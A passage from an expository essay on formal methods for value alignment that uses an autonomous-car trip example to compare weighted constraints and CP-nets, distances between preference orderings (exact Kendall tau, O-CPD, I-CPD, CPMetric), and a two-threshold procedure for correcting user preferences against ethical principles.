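Of the first two trips, adding costs favours the one with a single serious fault over the one with two smaller faults. Loreggia and colleagues consider this method a natural fit for utilitarianism, since minimising total cost amounts to maximising total utility. Comparing worst grades reverses the ranking. They recommend this method where safety is critical, because good conduct elsewhere cannot make up for one dangerous fault. But it also ties the first trip with the third. Once the car is driving at the limit past the children, squeezing the cyclist doesn't make its grade any worse, which is hard to accept.

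The choice of combining rule is therefore partly an ethical one. Loreggia and colleagues ask what properties such a rule should have. Its result should presumably not depend on the order of the constraints. They are less sure whether to require that a combination never be more ethical than any of its parts. Both rules above meet this requirement, so a car cannot make up for treating one cyclist badly by treating another well.

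Soft constraints can represent any partial ordering. Finding the best outcome can be very slow, although fast methods exist for some cases, such as fuzzy problems in which the links between features form a tree. More fundamentally, someone has to supply the grades, and some ethical theories rank actions without giving any basis for numbers.

Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the planning module in driving software usually picks the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang writes that nobody claims these weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

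### CP-nets

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) describes a formalism for expressing preferences without numbers. The person building a CP-net first lists the features and the values each can take. For each feature, she then names its parents, the features that can affect which of its values is better. She draws an arrow from each parent to the feature that depends on it. The resulting graph is acyclic if no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Finally, she writes a preference table for each feature, ordering its values for every combination of its parents' values. Each row holds all else equal, so it compares only outcomes that agree on every other feature.

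In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine. If she starts with fish soup and white wine, changing the wine to red makes the meal worse. Then changing the soup to vegetable makes it worse again, and so does changing the wine back to white. Each step is a worsening flip, a change of one feature to a less preferred value while the others stay the same. One outcome is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. These rankings make up the induced order, which is a partial ordering whenever the net is acyclic.

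The diner's tables put all four meals in a single order. Fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right one, so the tables imply that getting the soup wrong is worse than getting the wine wrong, although she never said so. Boutilier and colleagues point out that preferences about parent variables generally take priority in this way. This hardly matters for dinner, but someone writing ethical principles should check which priorities the arrows have introduced.

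The trip's CP-nets have no arrows because its features are independent. The principles' CP-net consists of three one-row tables: slow is better than at the limit, wide is better than narrow, and the main road is better than the shortcut. The passenger's net reverses the first table and keeps the other two. One trip is better than another under the principles if the other departs from them on all the same features and at least one more. For example, the slow, narrow trip by the main road is better than the slow, narrow trip by the shortcut. The eight possible trips form 28 pairs, of which this rule ranks 19 and leaves 9 unranked. The passenger's net also ranks 19 pairs, but not all the same ones.

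Finding the best outcome of an acyclic net is easy, because the number of steps grows only linearly with the number of features. The program processes parents before the features that depend on them and gives each feature its best value given the choices already made. For the trip, it picks slow, wide and main road under the principles. Under the passenger's preferences, it picks at the limit, wide and main road. The method also works when some values are already fixed. If a burst pipe closes the main road, the program sets the route to the shortcut and still picks slow and wide, whereas under the hard constraints the car had no guidance.

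### Comparing two given outcomes

Comparing two particular outcomes can be much harder than finding the best one. The program has to search for a chain of flips from one to the other. The chain may change the same feature several times, and a wrong early step can lead to a dead end. Boutilier and colleagues give a method for two-valued features whose arrows form a tree, with a running time that grows with the square of the number of features. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for some other acyclic nets, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, including those with cycles. Computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

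Loreggia and colleagues worry about a machine that faces two disastrous options and has little time to find out which is worse. Boutilier and colleagues offer a partial answer for acyclic nets, in which a program can quickly identify one of the two outcomes that the other does not beat. A car with little time to decide can choose that outcome without knowing whether it is better or the net doesn't rank the two. With three independent features, this problem doesn't arise because the program only has to check each feature in turn.

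CP-nets cannot represent some orderings. For example, the three tables for the principles cannot express the view that driving slowly past children matters more than giving a cyclist an extra half metre. Weighted constraints can express it easily, by giving the speed constraint a larger weight. Writing a CP-net requires no numbers, but the result leaves out how serious each fault is.

An ordinary CP-net also cannot represent circumstances that nobody is stating a preference about, such as whether an ambulance is waiting behind the car. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, encountered this problem when studying queue-jumping. They analysed 301 participants' answers to 25 scenarios set at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one, a customer has dropped his spoon and wants another. Participants judged whether jumping the queue was acceptable, and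 estimated how it would affect the people involved and what would happen if everyone did it. Their judgements varied with the harm they expected to others, but the researchers found no effect of the benefit to the queue-jumper.

To model these judgements, Awad and colleagues added two kinds of feature to the CP-net. Scenario features describe the situation, and evaluation features estimate the consequences. In the ambulance case, the vehicle behind would be a scenario feature and the risk to a hidden pedestrian would be an evaluation feature. People's preferences would be about whether to mount the kerb. The extended net does not rank outcomes from different scenarios against each other. It captures some of the flexibility that fixed rules lack, but Awad and colleagues present their work as a description of people's moral judgements rather than a claim about what is right.

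### What to do after breaking a duty

Some duties apply only when someone has broken another duty. A driver ought not to hit anything, but one who does ought to stop. If there has been no collision, the driver ought not to stop suddenly in the lane. Logicians call the duty to stop after a collision a contrary-to-duty obligation. Standard deontic logic, the formal logic of duty and permission, has trouble representing such obligations because it counts an act as obligatory only if it happens in every ideal world. Ideal worlds contain no collisions, so nobody in them stops because of one, and the logic yields no duty to stop.

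Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, respond by ranking the imperfect worlds as well. Their example is a town that forbids dogs, requires a fence around any house that has a dog, and forbids fences otherwise. They treat each obligation as a social preference for complying over not complying, all else equal, and make the fence depend on the dog. The driving case has the same structure, with the collision as parent and stopping as the feature that depends on it. The induced order, from best to worst, is:

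1. no collision, and the car drives on;
2. no collision, but the car stops in the lane;
3. a collision, and the car stops;
4. a collision, and the car drives on.

After a collision, only the last two outcomes are still possible. If the program takes the collision as given and completes the sweep, it chooses to stop. The same net can therefore guide the car both before and after the car has broken the main duty. A hard constraint against collisions could not guide the car after a collision, because it would rule out both remaining outcomes.

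Calegari and colleagues also use CP-nets to separate two kinds of permission. The town in their example expressly allows people to keep a cat or not, and the net represents this as indifference between the two. No rule mentions bobcats, so the net leaves having one and not having one unranked. Similarly, traffic law may expressly let a driver use either of two lanes but have no rule about letting people in from side roads. If an engineer recorded both as indifference, the net would not show that the second matter is still open and that an ethical principle could settle it without contradicting the law.

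Calegari and colleagues call their work preliminary, and the same five researchers returned to the problem in *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (2022). Their method requires somebody to foresee the breach and include it as a feature, so a net without a feature for a collision provides no guidance on what the car should do after one.

### Whether preferences are evidence of values

Loreggia and colleagues claim only that principles and preferences have the same structure. Many language model developers have gone further and treated people's preferences as a guide to their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identified in this practice: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that aligning a model with preference data is a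 sound way to make it safe.

Evidence against the first assumption has accumulated for decades. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews research on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. People may choose based on false information, or adapt their preferences to limited circumstances. A cyclist who always rides on the pavement may seem to prefer it, when she has adapted to drivers who pass too close. The paper also cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference.

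These findings count against learning principles from recorded behaviour. They are less of a problem for the trip, where somebody writes the principles in a separate net and nobody infers them from the passenger's preference for speed. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that values and preferences form a hierarchy. It cites a proposal to let people personalise a model as long as they do not violate certain community values or rules. Two orderings, with one taking priority, can represent that hierarchy while keeping values and preferences separate.

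Another of Li's criticisms does apply to CP-nets. Philosophers distinguish thin concepts such as "bad", which evaluate without describing much, from thick ones such as "cruel", which also indicate what is wrong. A preference with no reasons attached is thin in this sense. The CP-net for the principles records that wide is better than narrow but not why. If the car comes up behind a horse and rider, a person who knows the reason will see that it applies at least as strongly, while a program with only the table will find no entry for horses.

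Writing the net is also difficult. The 2025 literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* reports that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples. Tables about cyclists and school roads may therefore suit them better than questions about the importance of safety. But whoever chooses the features in those tables limits which values people can express.

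### Values that cannot be ranked together

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that, if he was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Weighted constraints assume a common measure. Once speed has a weight of 5 and room a weight of 4, any two trips are either ranked or exactly tied.

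*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting preferences, which makes people always choose one of two alternatives, with no option to call them incomparable. Wang explains that the resulting data don't show how people reached their choices. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may simply prefer Lisbon, may have found the two incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking about it. The record is the same in all three cases.

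CP-nets produce partial orderings, which allow outcomes to be incomparable, as nine pairs of trips show. This counts against the claim that a formal ordering must put every value on one scale. But an unranked pair in a CP-net shows only that the tables do not determine which outcome is better, and people may still find the choice easy. Suppose the trip had a fourth independent feature, signalling a second early or exactly on time, with early the better value. The net would not rank driving slowly and signalling on time against driving at the limit and signalling early, though hardly anyone would hesitate between them.

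Wang makes a similar complaint about Pareto methods, which keep every option that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Such methods would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Calegari and colleagues suggest that unranked pairs of this kind are fairly simple to fix by adding a dependency between features, but this does not work for the trip. Making the preferred amount of room depend on speed changes nothing if more room is better at both speeds. The community could rank the slow, narrow trip above the fast, wide one this way only by declaring that it is better to leave the cyclist less room at the higher speed.

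A more promising remedy, which Wang explores but does not test, combines several weighted models with slightly different weights. Each model represents one permissible way of balancing the objectives. If all the models rank the same option higher, so does the system. If their rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. For example, let the penalty for driving at the limit range from 5 to 7, that for a narrow pass from 4 to 6, and that for signalling on time from 0.1 to 0.2. Every model then ranks driving slowly above signalling early, but the models differ on whether speed or room matters more. This leaves far fewer pairs unranked than the CP-net does, although someone must justify the ranges.

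Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, accepts that ethical criteria are often incommensurable but argues that alignment is possible only in a common space with a measure of distance. He proposes to infer how a person weighs her criteria from the strategies she accepts. If she accepts an automatic system's strategy, it must be optimal for some weighting of her criteria, which limits what the weights can be. By this reasoning, a woman who gets into a driverless taxi reveals how she weighs safety against time, but she may have had no other way home. A measure of distance also doesn't require such weights, since one can count the pairs that two rankings order differently.

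A system facing several undominated options still has to act. *The Specification Trap* observes that it must weigh them implicitly, pick one arbitrarily or ask a human, and that asking every time is impractical. Wang agrees that a car could not hand every hard choice back to its driver. But *The Specification Trap* overlooks that the passenger's preferences could decide, as in the case where the car detected a waiting driver too late to brake gently.

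This is harmless when the options affect only the passenger. But suppose the road ahead is about to narrow. The car can drive slowly past the children and then pass the cyclist with little room, or it can drive past the children at the speed limit and overtake the cyclist with plenty of room before the road narrows. The principles do not rank these two trips. The passenger prefers the second for both speed and room, so the car takes it, which puts the children at greater risk.

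## Measuring the distance between preferences and principles

The passenger's CP-net and the principles' CP-net differ in only one of three tables, but they treat half of the 28 pairs of trips differently. A distance expresses such differences as a single number. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues define one in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018), partly to detect conflicts between preferences and outside priorities. In their example, members of a hiring committee should compare their preferences among the candidates with laws and guidelines on diversity. Their companion paper, *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, uses the distance to check whether preferences are compatible with ethical principles.

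### Counting the pairs that two orderings rank differently

In 1938 the statistician M. G. Kendall published a way of comparing two total orderings, which amounts to counting the pairs that they put in opposite orders. CP-nets usually leave some pairs unranked, so Loreggia and colleagues extend this Kendall tau distance to partial orderings. They go through every pair of outcomes and add:

- 0 if both orderings rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it;
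- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways;
- a penalty *p*, at least 0.5 but less than 1, if only one of them ranks it.

The lower limit on *p* comes from the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two rankings never exceed the total distance through a third. Suppose one person ranks the main road above the shortcut, another ranks the shortcut above the main road, and a third ranks neither above the other. The first two people are at a distance of 1, and each is at a distance of *p* from the third. If *p* were 0.4, the total distance through the third person would be 0.8, less than the direct distance of 1. The upper limit ensures that leaving a pair unranked counts as a smaller difference than reversing it.

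The total grows with the number of outcomes, so Loreggia and colleagues divide it by the number of pairs that at least one of the orderings ranks. The result is 0 for identical orderings and 1 for completely reversed ones.

### The distance for the trip

The passenger's preferences differ from the principles only on speed. The effect of this difference depends on which features distinguish the two trips in a pair.

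| The two trips differ on | Pairs | Ranked in opposite ways | Ranked by one net only | Ranked the same way | Ranked by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed and one other feature | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three features | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Room, route or both, but not speed | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

With *p* = 0.5, the four reversed pairs add 4 and the ten one-sided pairs add 5, for a total of 9. Dividing by the 24 pairs that at least one net ranks gives a distance of 9/24, or 0.375. The choice of penalty matters a good deal, since the distance would be nearly 14/24, or 0.58, if *p* were close to 1.

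Only the passenger ranks five of the ten one-sided pairs. For example, he prefers driving at the limit with a wide pass to driving slowly with a narrow one, and the principles leave these two unranked. His preference contradicts no principle, yet such pairs contribute 2.5 of the 9 points. A distance has to be the same in both directions, so it cannot count the passenger's extra rankings less than the principles' extra rankings. There is some reason to count them anyway, since a preference of this kind led the car to drive faster past the children where the road narrowed.

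The distance also falls less than one might expect as the two nets agree about more things. Suppose they have *n* independent features and disagree on only one. Counting the pairs as in the table gives, for *p* = 0.5, a distance of

3^(n − 1) / (4 × 3^(n − 1) − 3 × 2^(n − 1)).

This is 0.375 for three features and about 0.258 for nine, and it never drops below a quarter. A passenger who agrees with the community on nineteen of twenty matters is still a quarter of the way to complete opposition, because his one disagreement leaves many pairs that only one of the nets ranks.

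### Why the exact distance takes so long

With *n* two-valued features there are 2^*n* outcomes. Nine features give 512 outcomes and 130,816 pairs, and twenty give about 550 billion pairs. The program must also find out whether and how each net ranks each pair, and Boutilier and colleagues showed that this step can itself be slow.

Loreggia and colleagues also argue that no program can quickly decide even whether the distance is zero, unless the problem classes P and NP are equal, which most computer scientists think is false. They rely on an earlier result about testing whether two CP-nets are equivalent. That result cannot hold for the nets they study, which are acyclic, with complete tables and no redundant arrows. As the paper points out, two such nets induce the same ordering only if their arrows and tables are identical. A program can check this quickly. The exact distance may well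 be hard to compute when it isn't zero, but this remains a conjecture.

### O-CPD

Loreggia and colleagues offer two approximations that a program can calculate from the tables without listing the outcomes. O-CPD, or O-legal CP-net distance, requires the two nets to be O-legal, meaning that a single order of the features puts every feature after its parents in both nets. No such order exists if one diner chooses her wine to suit her soup and another chooses his soup to suit his wine.

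The feature order turns each partial ordering into a total one. The program sorts the outcomes by the first feature, with the better value on top, then sorts each group by the second feature, and so on, as a dictionary sorts words letter by letter. O-CPD is the number of pairs that appear in opposite orders in the two sorted lists, divided by the total number of pairs.

If speed is the most important feature of the trip, the principles' list has the four slow trips at the top and the passenger's list has them at the bottom, so all 16 pairs of a slow trip and a fast one are reversed. If speed is the least important feature, it only decides between trips that are otherwise the same, so only four pairs are reversed.

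| Place of speed in the order | Pairs reversed | O-CPD |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 of 28 | 4/7, about 0.571 |
| Second | 8 of 28 | 2/7, about 0.286 |
| Last | 4 of 28 | 1/7, about 0.143 |

The trip's nets have no arrows, so all of these orders are allowed. The exact distance of 0.375 lies between the first two values. The spread widens with more features. For nine independent features and one disagreement, O-CPD can range from 1/511 to 256/511, depending on where the engineer puts the disputed feature in the order.

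To calculate O-CPD from the tables, the program first normalises them so that each feature has the same parents in both nets. Suppose another passenger, Ana, agrees with the principles about speed and route. If the car has driven slowly past the children, she is impatient and would rather it squeezed past the cyclist than waited for room. If it has driven past them at the speed limit, she prefers a wide pass. Room depends on speed in her net, so its table has two rows. The principles' table for room has only one row, so the program repeats it for each speed, which doesn't change the principles' ordering. Each row now has a counterpart in the other net, and the two nets differ in one entry, the preferred room after driving slowly.

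The program then works out how many pairs each differing entry reverses. Let *m* be the number of features, *k* the number of parents of the entry's feature and *f* the number of features that follow it in the order. An entry decides between two outcomes if they fit its context, agree on all earlier features and differ on its own. There are 2^(m − 1 − f − k) ways of filling in the earlier features, and each of the two outcomes can have any values for the later ones, which multiplies the number by 2^(2f). The formula is therefore:

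O-CPD = (sum of 2^(f + m − 1 − k) over the differing entries) / (2^(m − 1) × sum of 2^f over all features)

For the passenger, with speed first, the numerator is 2^(2 + 3 − 1 − 0) = 16 and the denominator is 4 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 28. For Ana, with the order speed, room, route, the numerator is 2^(1 + 3 − 1 − 1) = 4, so O-CPD is 1/7. Her exact distance is 4.5/23, or about 0.196.

### I-CPD

The other approximation, I-CPD or induced CP-net distance, needs no feature order and so works for any two acyclic nets. It starts from the pairs that differ on a single feature, which the tables rank directly. An entry whose feature has *k* parents ranks 2^(m − 1 − k) such pairs. The program doubles this number for every feature that directly depends on the entry's feature, to allow for some of the pairs that the nets rank through longer chains of flips. If *s* is the number of these dependent features, the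 formula is:

I-CPD = (sum of 2^(m − 1 − k + s) over the differing entries) / (sum of 2^(m − 1 − k + s) over all features)

None of the trip's features has parents or dependants. The single differing entry contributes 2^2 = 4 to the numerator, and the three features contribute 4 each to the denominator, so I-CPD is 4/12, or 1/3. It would be the same whichever of the three features the passenger's preferences and the principles differed on.

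The printed formula has a fault that doesn't appear in the trip example. Its denominator counts each feature once, although a feature with parents has several entries that may differ. Reversing every entry in the tables of the diner whose wine depends on her soup gives 4 from the soup entry and 1 from each of the two wine entries, or 6 in total, but the denominator is 4 + 1 = 5. The distance is therefore 1.2, when it should be 1 for a complete reversal. Counting every entry in the denominator corrects this, but it also lowers I-CPD for Ana from 1/7 to 1/8, which is slightly further from her exact distance.

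### How close the approximations come

Loreggia and colleagues had no collection of real CP-nets to test these measures on, so they generated 1,000 random ones for each size from two to nine features, with *p* set to 0.5. At nine features, computing the exact distance between two nets took about 33 seconds, while each approximation took 27 milliseconds.

They then took one net as a reference and asked which of two others was closer to it. O-CPD gave a different answer from the exact distance in about 9 per cent of these comparisons, and I-CPD in about 13 per cent. These rates stayed fairly stable as the nets grew. Two simpler measures that recorded only which table entries matched did significantly worse.

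The size of the errors is less clear. The paper claims in one place that the average error is never more than 10 per cent, and in another that no approximation is more than 10 per cent away from the true distance. The trip refutes the second, stronger claim, since its O-CPD of 4/7 is 52 per cent too high. The paper reports an average error of about 7 per cent for I-CPD on nets that are not O-legal, but the scale on its chart for O-legal nets runs to 25 per cent, which suggests that some averages were above 10 per cent.

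The averages are also hard to interpret because overestimates can cancel underestimates. For each pair of nets, the researchers subtracted the approximate distance from the exact distance and divided the result by the exact distance, keeping the sign. The three values of O-CPD for the trip are 52 per cent too high, 24 per cent too low and 62 per cent too low. Their average error is 11 per cent with the signs and 46 per cent without them.

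A later paper by the same four researchers reports that I-CPD's average unsigned error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.058 at three features and 0.037 at seven. The approximation is therefore reasonably good for random nets, but ethical principles may not resemble them. Most possible nets have many arrows, because there are far more ways to fill in large tables than small ones. Each arrow reduces the number of unranked pairs, which cause the errors. Loreggia and colleagues prove that nets without arrows have the most unranked pairs. If two such nets have nine features and disagree on one, I-CPD is 1/9, or 0.111, while the exact distance is about 0.258. An engineer who writes principles as a list of separate statements, as in the trip example, should expect errors of this kind.

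### Training a neural network to predict the distance

The later paper, *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), presents a neural network of the same name that learns from examples to predict the exact distance. The network has a siamese design, in which a pair of encoders processes the two nets in parallel. Each encoder receives a matrix describing the arrows of its net and a table of the preferred values in every context, and condenses them into a short list of numbers. Further layers combine the two lists to predict the distance. In some versions, the researchers first trained the encoders to compress and reconstruct a net, then reused what the encoders had learned.

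For each size from three to seven features, they again generated 1,000 random nets. They set aside 100 for testing and trained the network on pairs of the other 900, along with the exact distance between the nets in each pair. They repeated this with ten different splits. The table gives the average error of the best version, and the time taken to decide which of two nets is closer to a third.

| Features | Error, CPMetric | Error, I-CPD | Time, CPMetric (ms) | Time, I-CPD (ms) |
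|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0421 | 0.0576 | 0.087 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.0242 | 0.0526 | 0.098 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.0261 | 0.0463 | 0.100 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 0.0255 | 0.0405 | 0.114 | 3.16 |
| 7 | 0.0252 | 0.0373 | 0.138 | 4.65 |

CPMetric was more accurate at every size and, at seven features, more than thirty times as fast. Over 5 × 10^40 nets are possible with seven two-valued features, so CPMetric must have generalized from the tiny fraction in its training data.

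In a second task, the network had to place each distance in one of ten equal intervals. Loreggia and colleagues report an accuracy above 70 per cent for all sizes, but their table shows 65 to 69 per cent at seven features. They measured accuracy by the F-score, which takes account of both false and missed assignments. Guessing would have scored about 19 per cent. At seven features, the network's advantage over I-CPD in this task had almost disappeared, and one version of the network did worse.

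The training examples are a more serious limitation. Each needs an exact distance, which is slow to compute, especially for the large nets that need the method most. The researchers hoped that encoders trained on small nets could help with larger ones, but left this for future work. Examples of very small and very large distances are also scarce, because two random nets are usually a moderate distance apart. This matters because an engineer checking a passenger's preferences will often want to know whether they are very close to the principles. When the researchers thinned out the common distances to balance the data, the error at three features more than doubled.

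The network's design also doesn't guarantee that its predictions behave like a distance. They might change if someone swapped the two nets, or they might violate the triangle inequality. With O-CPD and I-CPD, an engineer can at least trace the number back to particular entries in the tables.

### Other ways of comparing and combining preferences

*Comparing Preferences Expressed by CP-networks*, by Wicker and Doyle, developed quickly computable distances between CP-nets before the 2018 paper on O-CPD and I-CPD, which describes itself as the first such attempt its authors knew of. *Service Selection based on Similarity Measurement for Conditional Qualitative Preference*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also proposed a similarity measure, for recommending services to people with similar tastes.

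One way to avoid approximation is to use a different formalism, the lexicographic preference tree, which ranks features by importance and compares two outcomes on the most important feature on which they differ. This always produces a total ordering, so no pairs are left unranked. In *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, Li and Kazimipour compute the exact Kendall tau distance between two such trees. Each pair of outcomes has one deciding feature in each tree, so their algorithm goes through the combinations of deciding features and calculates how many pairs the two trees order differently for each combination.

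Suppose the principles rank speed as most important, then room, then route, while the passenger ranks room first, then speed, then route. In 8 pairs, speed determines both the principles' preference and the passenger's, and the two preferences are opposite in all 8. In another 8 pairs, speed determines the principles' preference and room determines the passenger's, and the two differ in the 4 where the slow trip has the narrow pass. They match in all the other pairs, so the distance is 12/28, or 3/7. O-CPD could not represent this difference in importance, because it sorts both lists by the same feature order. But a tree can also be too strict, since under the principles' tree no improvement in room or route can make up for the slightest fault in speed.

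*Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (Ali, Yang and Zilles, 2023) also uses CP-nets but counts only swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ on a single feature. A complete net ranks every swap, and a program can read the ranking from the net's tables. The passenger's preferences and the principles differ on the ranking of 4 of the trip's 12 swaps, a share of 1/3, which is the same as I-CPD.

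They use this count to combine several people's nets into the one that disagrees least with all of them. The best combined net can be enormous, because if each person lets the same preference depend on a different feature, the combined net may have to make it depend on all of those features. A simpler method picks whichever person's table disagrees least with the others, which always gives less than twice the minimum disagreement. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result is at most a third above the minimum if no feature has more than one parent. It is still unknown whether an efficient method can achieve this for all nets.

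Loreggia and colleagues connect O-CPD with voting. Passengers could decide on speed by majority, then on room given the chosen speed, and so on. This elects the same trip as finding the single net with the smallest total O-CPD to the passengers' nets and taking the trip it ranks first. But all these methods treat the nets as equals, so passengers in a hurry could outvote the principles, as they could outvote the dummy agent that Greene and colleagues considered. In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki likewise look for a formal middle ground between people with conflicting opinions. That may suit a deliberation about what the principles should be, but a car with imposed principles is not supposed to compromise between them and its passenger's preferences.

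Hard constraints complicate the comparison further. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, by Alkhiri and Mouhoub, compares nets with the same arrows and constraints. It defines similarity as the share of swaps that both nets rank the same way, so identical nets score 1. In its worked example, two diners differ on 2 of 12 swaps. The paper gives their similarity as 2/12, but by its own definition it should be 10/12.

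Their formula also counts swaps between outcomes that the constraints forbid. If a burst pipe closes the main road, only four trips remain, with four swaps between them. The passenger and the principles disagree on two of these swaps, but the formula still counts 4 disagreements out of 12. The exact Kendall tau distance rises from 0.375 to 0.5 when only the remaining trips are compared, because the closure removes many of the pairs of trips they agreed on.

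### Trivial and serious disagreements

Suppose the trip's third feature were signalling (early or on time) instead of route. A passenger who disagreed with the principles only about signalling would be at a distance of 0.375, the same as one who disagreed only about driving slowly past children. I-CPD also gives both passengers the same distance, because neither measure weights reversals by how serious they are.

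O-CPD gives more weight to features that come early in the order, and an engineer could use this by listing the most serious first. With speed first, room second and signalling last, the distances would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. But each feature then counts twice as much as the next, whatever the real difference in seriousness. Parents must also come before the features that depend on them, so a serious feature that depends on a trivial one would count for less.

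*Distances Between Partial Preference Orderings* (2024) criticises most measures in this tradition for ignoring both the relevance of the things ranked and their position in the ordering. Position matters here because the car will normally choose a trip from near the top. Ana's favourite trip is slow, by the main road, with a narrow pass, so following her preferences would mean squeezing the cyclist. Another passenger, Ben, also agrees with the principles about speed and route, but he wants a narrow pass only if the car has driven past the children at the limit. His favourite trip is the one that ranks highest under the principles. Yet Ana and Ben are both 4.5/23 from the principles, and each of the two approximations also gives them equal distances.

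Weighting the pairs would account for seriousness but not position. For instance, one could count swaps and multiply each by a penalty for the feature concerned. With penalties of 5 for speed, 4 for room and 0.1 for signalling, the passenger who wants to drive at the limit would be at a distance of 5/9.1, or 0.55, and the one who wants to signal later would be at 0.01. But this would require numerical penalties, which CP-nets avoid.

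## Using two thresholds to approve or correct a decision

The car needs a rule for choosing how to drive when the passenger's preferences are 0.375 away from the principles. *Value Alignment Via Tractable Preference Distance* (Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable, 2018), a chapter in a book on AI safety, proposes a rule based on such distances. It follows the user's preferences if they are close enough to the principles, and otherwise looks for a compromise.

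### The procedure

Rossi and Mattei summarise the procedure. La Forgia, a student who took notes on a lecture that Loreggia gave in March 2021, adds the ranges of the two thresholds. The steps are:

1. Describe the user's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical principles as another, using the same features.
2. Choose a preference threshold between 0 and 1, and a decision threshold between 1 and *n*.
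3. Calculate the distance between the two nets, using a quick approximation.
4. If this distance is within the preference threshold, choose the outcome the user likes best.
5. Otherwise, go down the user's preference ordering and choose the first outcome that is within the decision threshold of the one the principles favour most.

Step 5 requires a distance between two outcomes, not between two nets. Rossi and Mattei mention this distance without defining it, as does CartaBinaria's *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, another set of student notes on the same lecture. The range from 1 to *n* suggests that the distance is the number of features on which the two outcomes differ, where *n* is the total number of features. This is a guess, but for the trip this number equals the number of worsening flips from the best outcome under the principles, so a definition based on flips would give the same results.

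In La Forgia's notes, the car accepts an outcome only if its distance from the best outcome under the principles is less than the decision threshold, so a threshold of 1 allows only that best outcome. A simpler measure is the tolerance, the largest number of differing features that the car accepts. For the trip, decision thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 give tolerances of zero, one and two.

Step 5 also assumes that the user's outcomes form a single list, which an engineer can get by sorting them as for O-CPD.

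### The experiment

According to La Forgia, the researchers tested the procedure with an invented ethical system and two agents. The "Devil" agent's preferences were very far from the ethical system, so the procedure looked for a trade-off. The "Angel" agent behaved well and could act on its own preferences. The notes describe the results for both agents as very good but contain no figures.

In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues restate the main finding of the 2018 work, that when a decision conforms to the principles, its quality as judged by the user's preferences "does not significantly degrade". They give no figure for the loss and do not explain how large a loss would be significant.

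This is weak evidence, because almost any measure of distance would separate a devil from an angel. The harder cases are people like the passenger, who agrees with the community about most things. The finding also covers only the loss of quality for the user. A procedure that let everybody do as they liked would cause no such loss, so an evaluation would also need to measure how well the corrected decisions treated other people.

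### The trip with a preference threshold of 0.3

With a preference threshold of 0.3, whether the car follows the passenger's preferences depends on how the engineer measures the distance.

| Measure | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Kendall tau distance, *p* = 0.5 | 0.375 | Rejected |
| O-CPD, speed first | 4/7, about 0.571 | Rejected |
| O-CPD, speed second | 2/7, about 0.286 | Accepted |
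| O-CPD, speed last | 1/7, about 0.143 | Accepted |
| I-CPD | 1/3, about 0.333 | Rejected |

If the engineer uses O-CPD and happens to list room before speed, the car drives past the children at the speed limit. The principles' tables don't specify which feature to put first, so by choosing the order she has made an ethical decision, perhaps without noticing.

I-CPD avoids this problem, but with a threshold of 0.35 it gives a different result from the exact distance. The engineer could use the exact distance instead, since its slow calculation matters less if the car compares the two nets before it sets off.

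### Looking for a compromise

Suppose the engineer puts speed first, then room, then route, and the car rejects the passenger's preferences. The car then goes down the engineer's list, comparing each trip with the one ranked highest under the principles, which is the slow trip by the main road with a wide pass.

| Place in the passenger's order | Trip | Features that differ from the principles' favourite |
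|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the limit, wide, main road | 1 |
| 2 | At the limit, wide, shortcut | 2 |
| 3 | At the limit, narrow, main road | 2 |
| 4 | At the limit, narrow, shortcut | 3 |
| 5 | Slow, wide, main road | 0 |
| 6 | Slow, wide, shortcut | 1 |
| 7 | Slow, narrow, main road | 1 |
| 8 | Slow, narrow, shortcut | 2 |

With a tolerance of one, the car accepts the first trip on the list. It therefore drives past the children at the limit, even though it rejected the passenger's preferences because he wanted to do that. With a tolerance of zero, it goes down to the fifth trip, which ranks highest under the principles. There is no intermediate outcome because the passenger's preferences and the principles differ on only one feature, and the car must follow one or the other.

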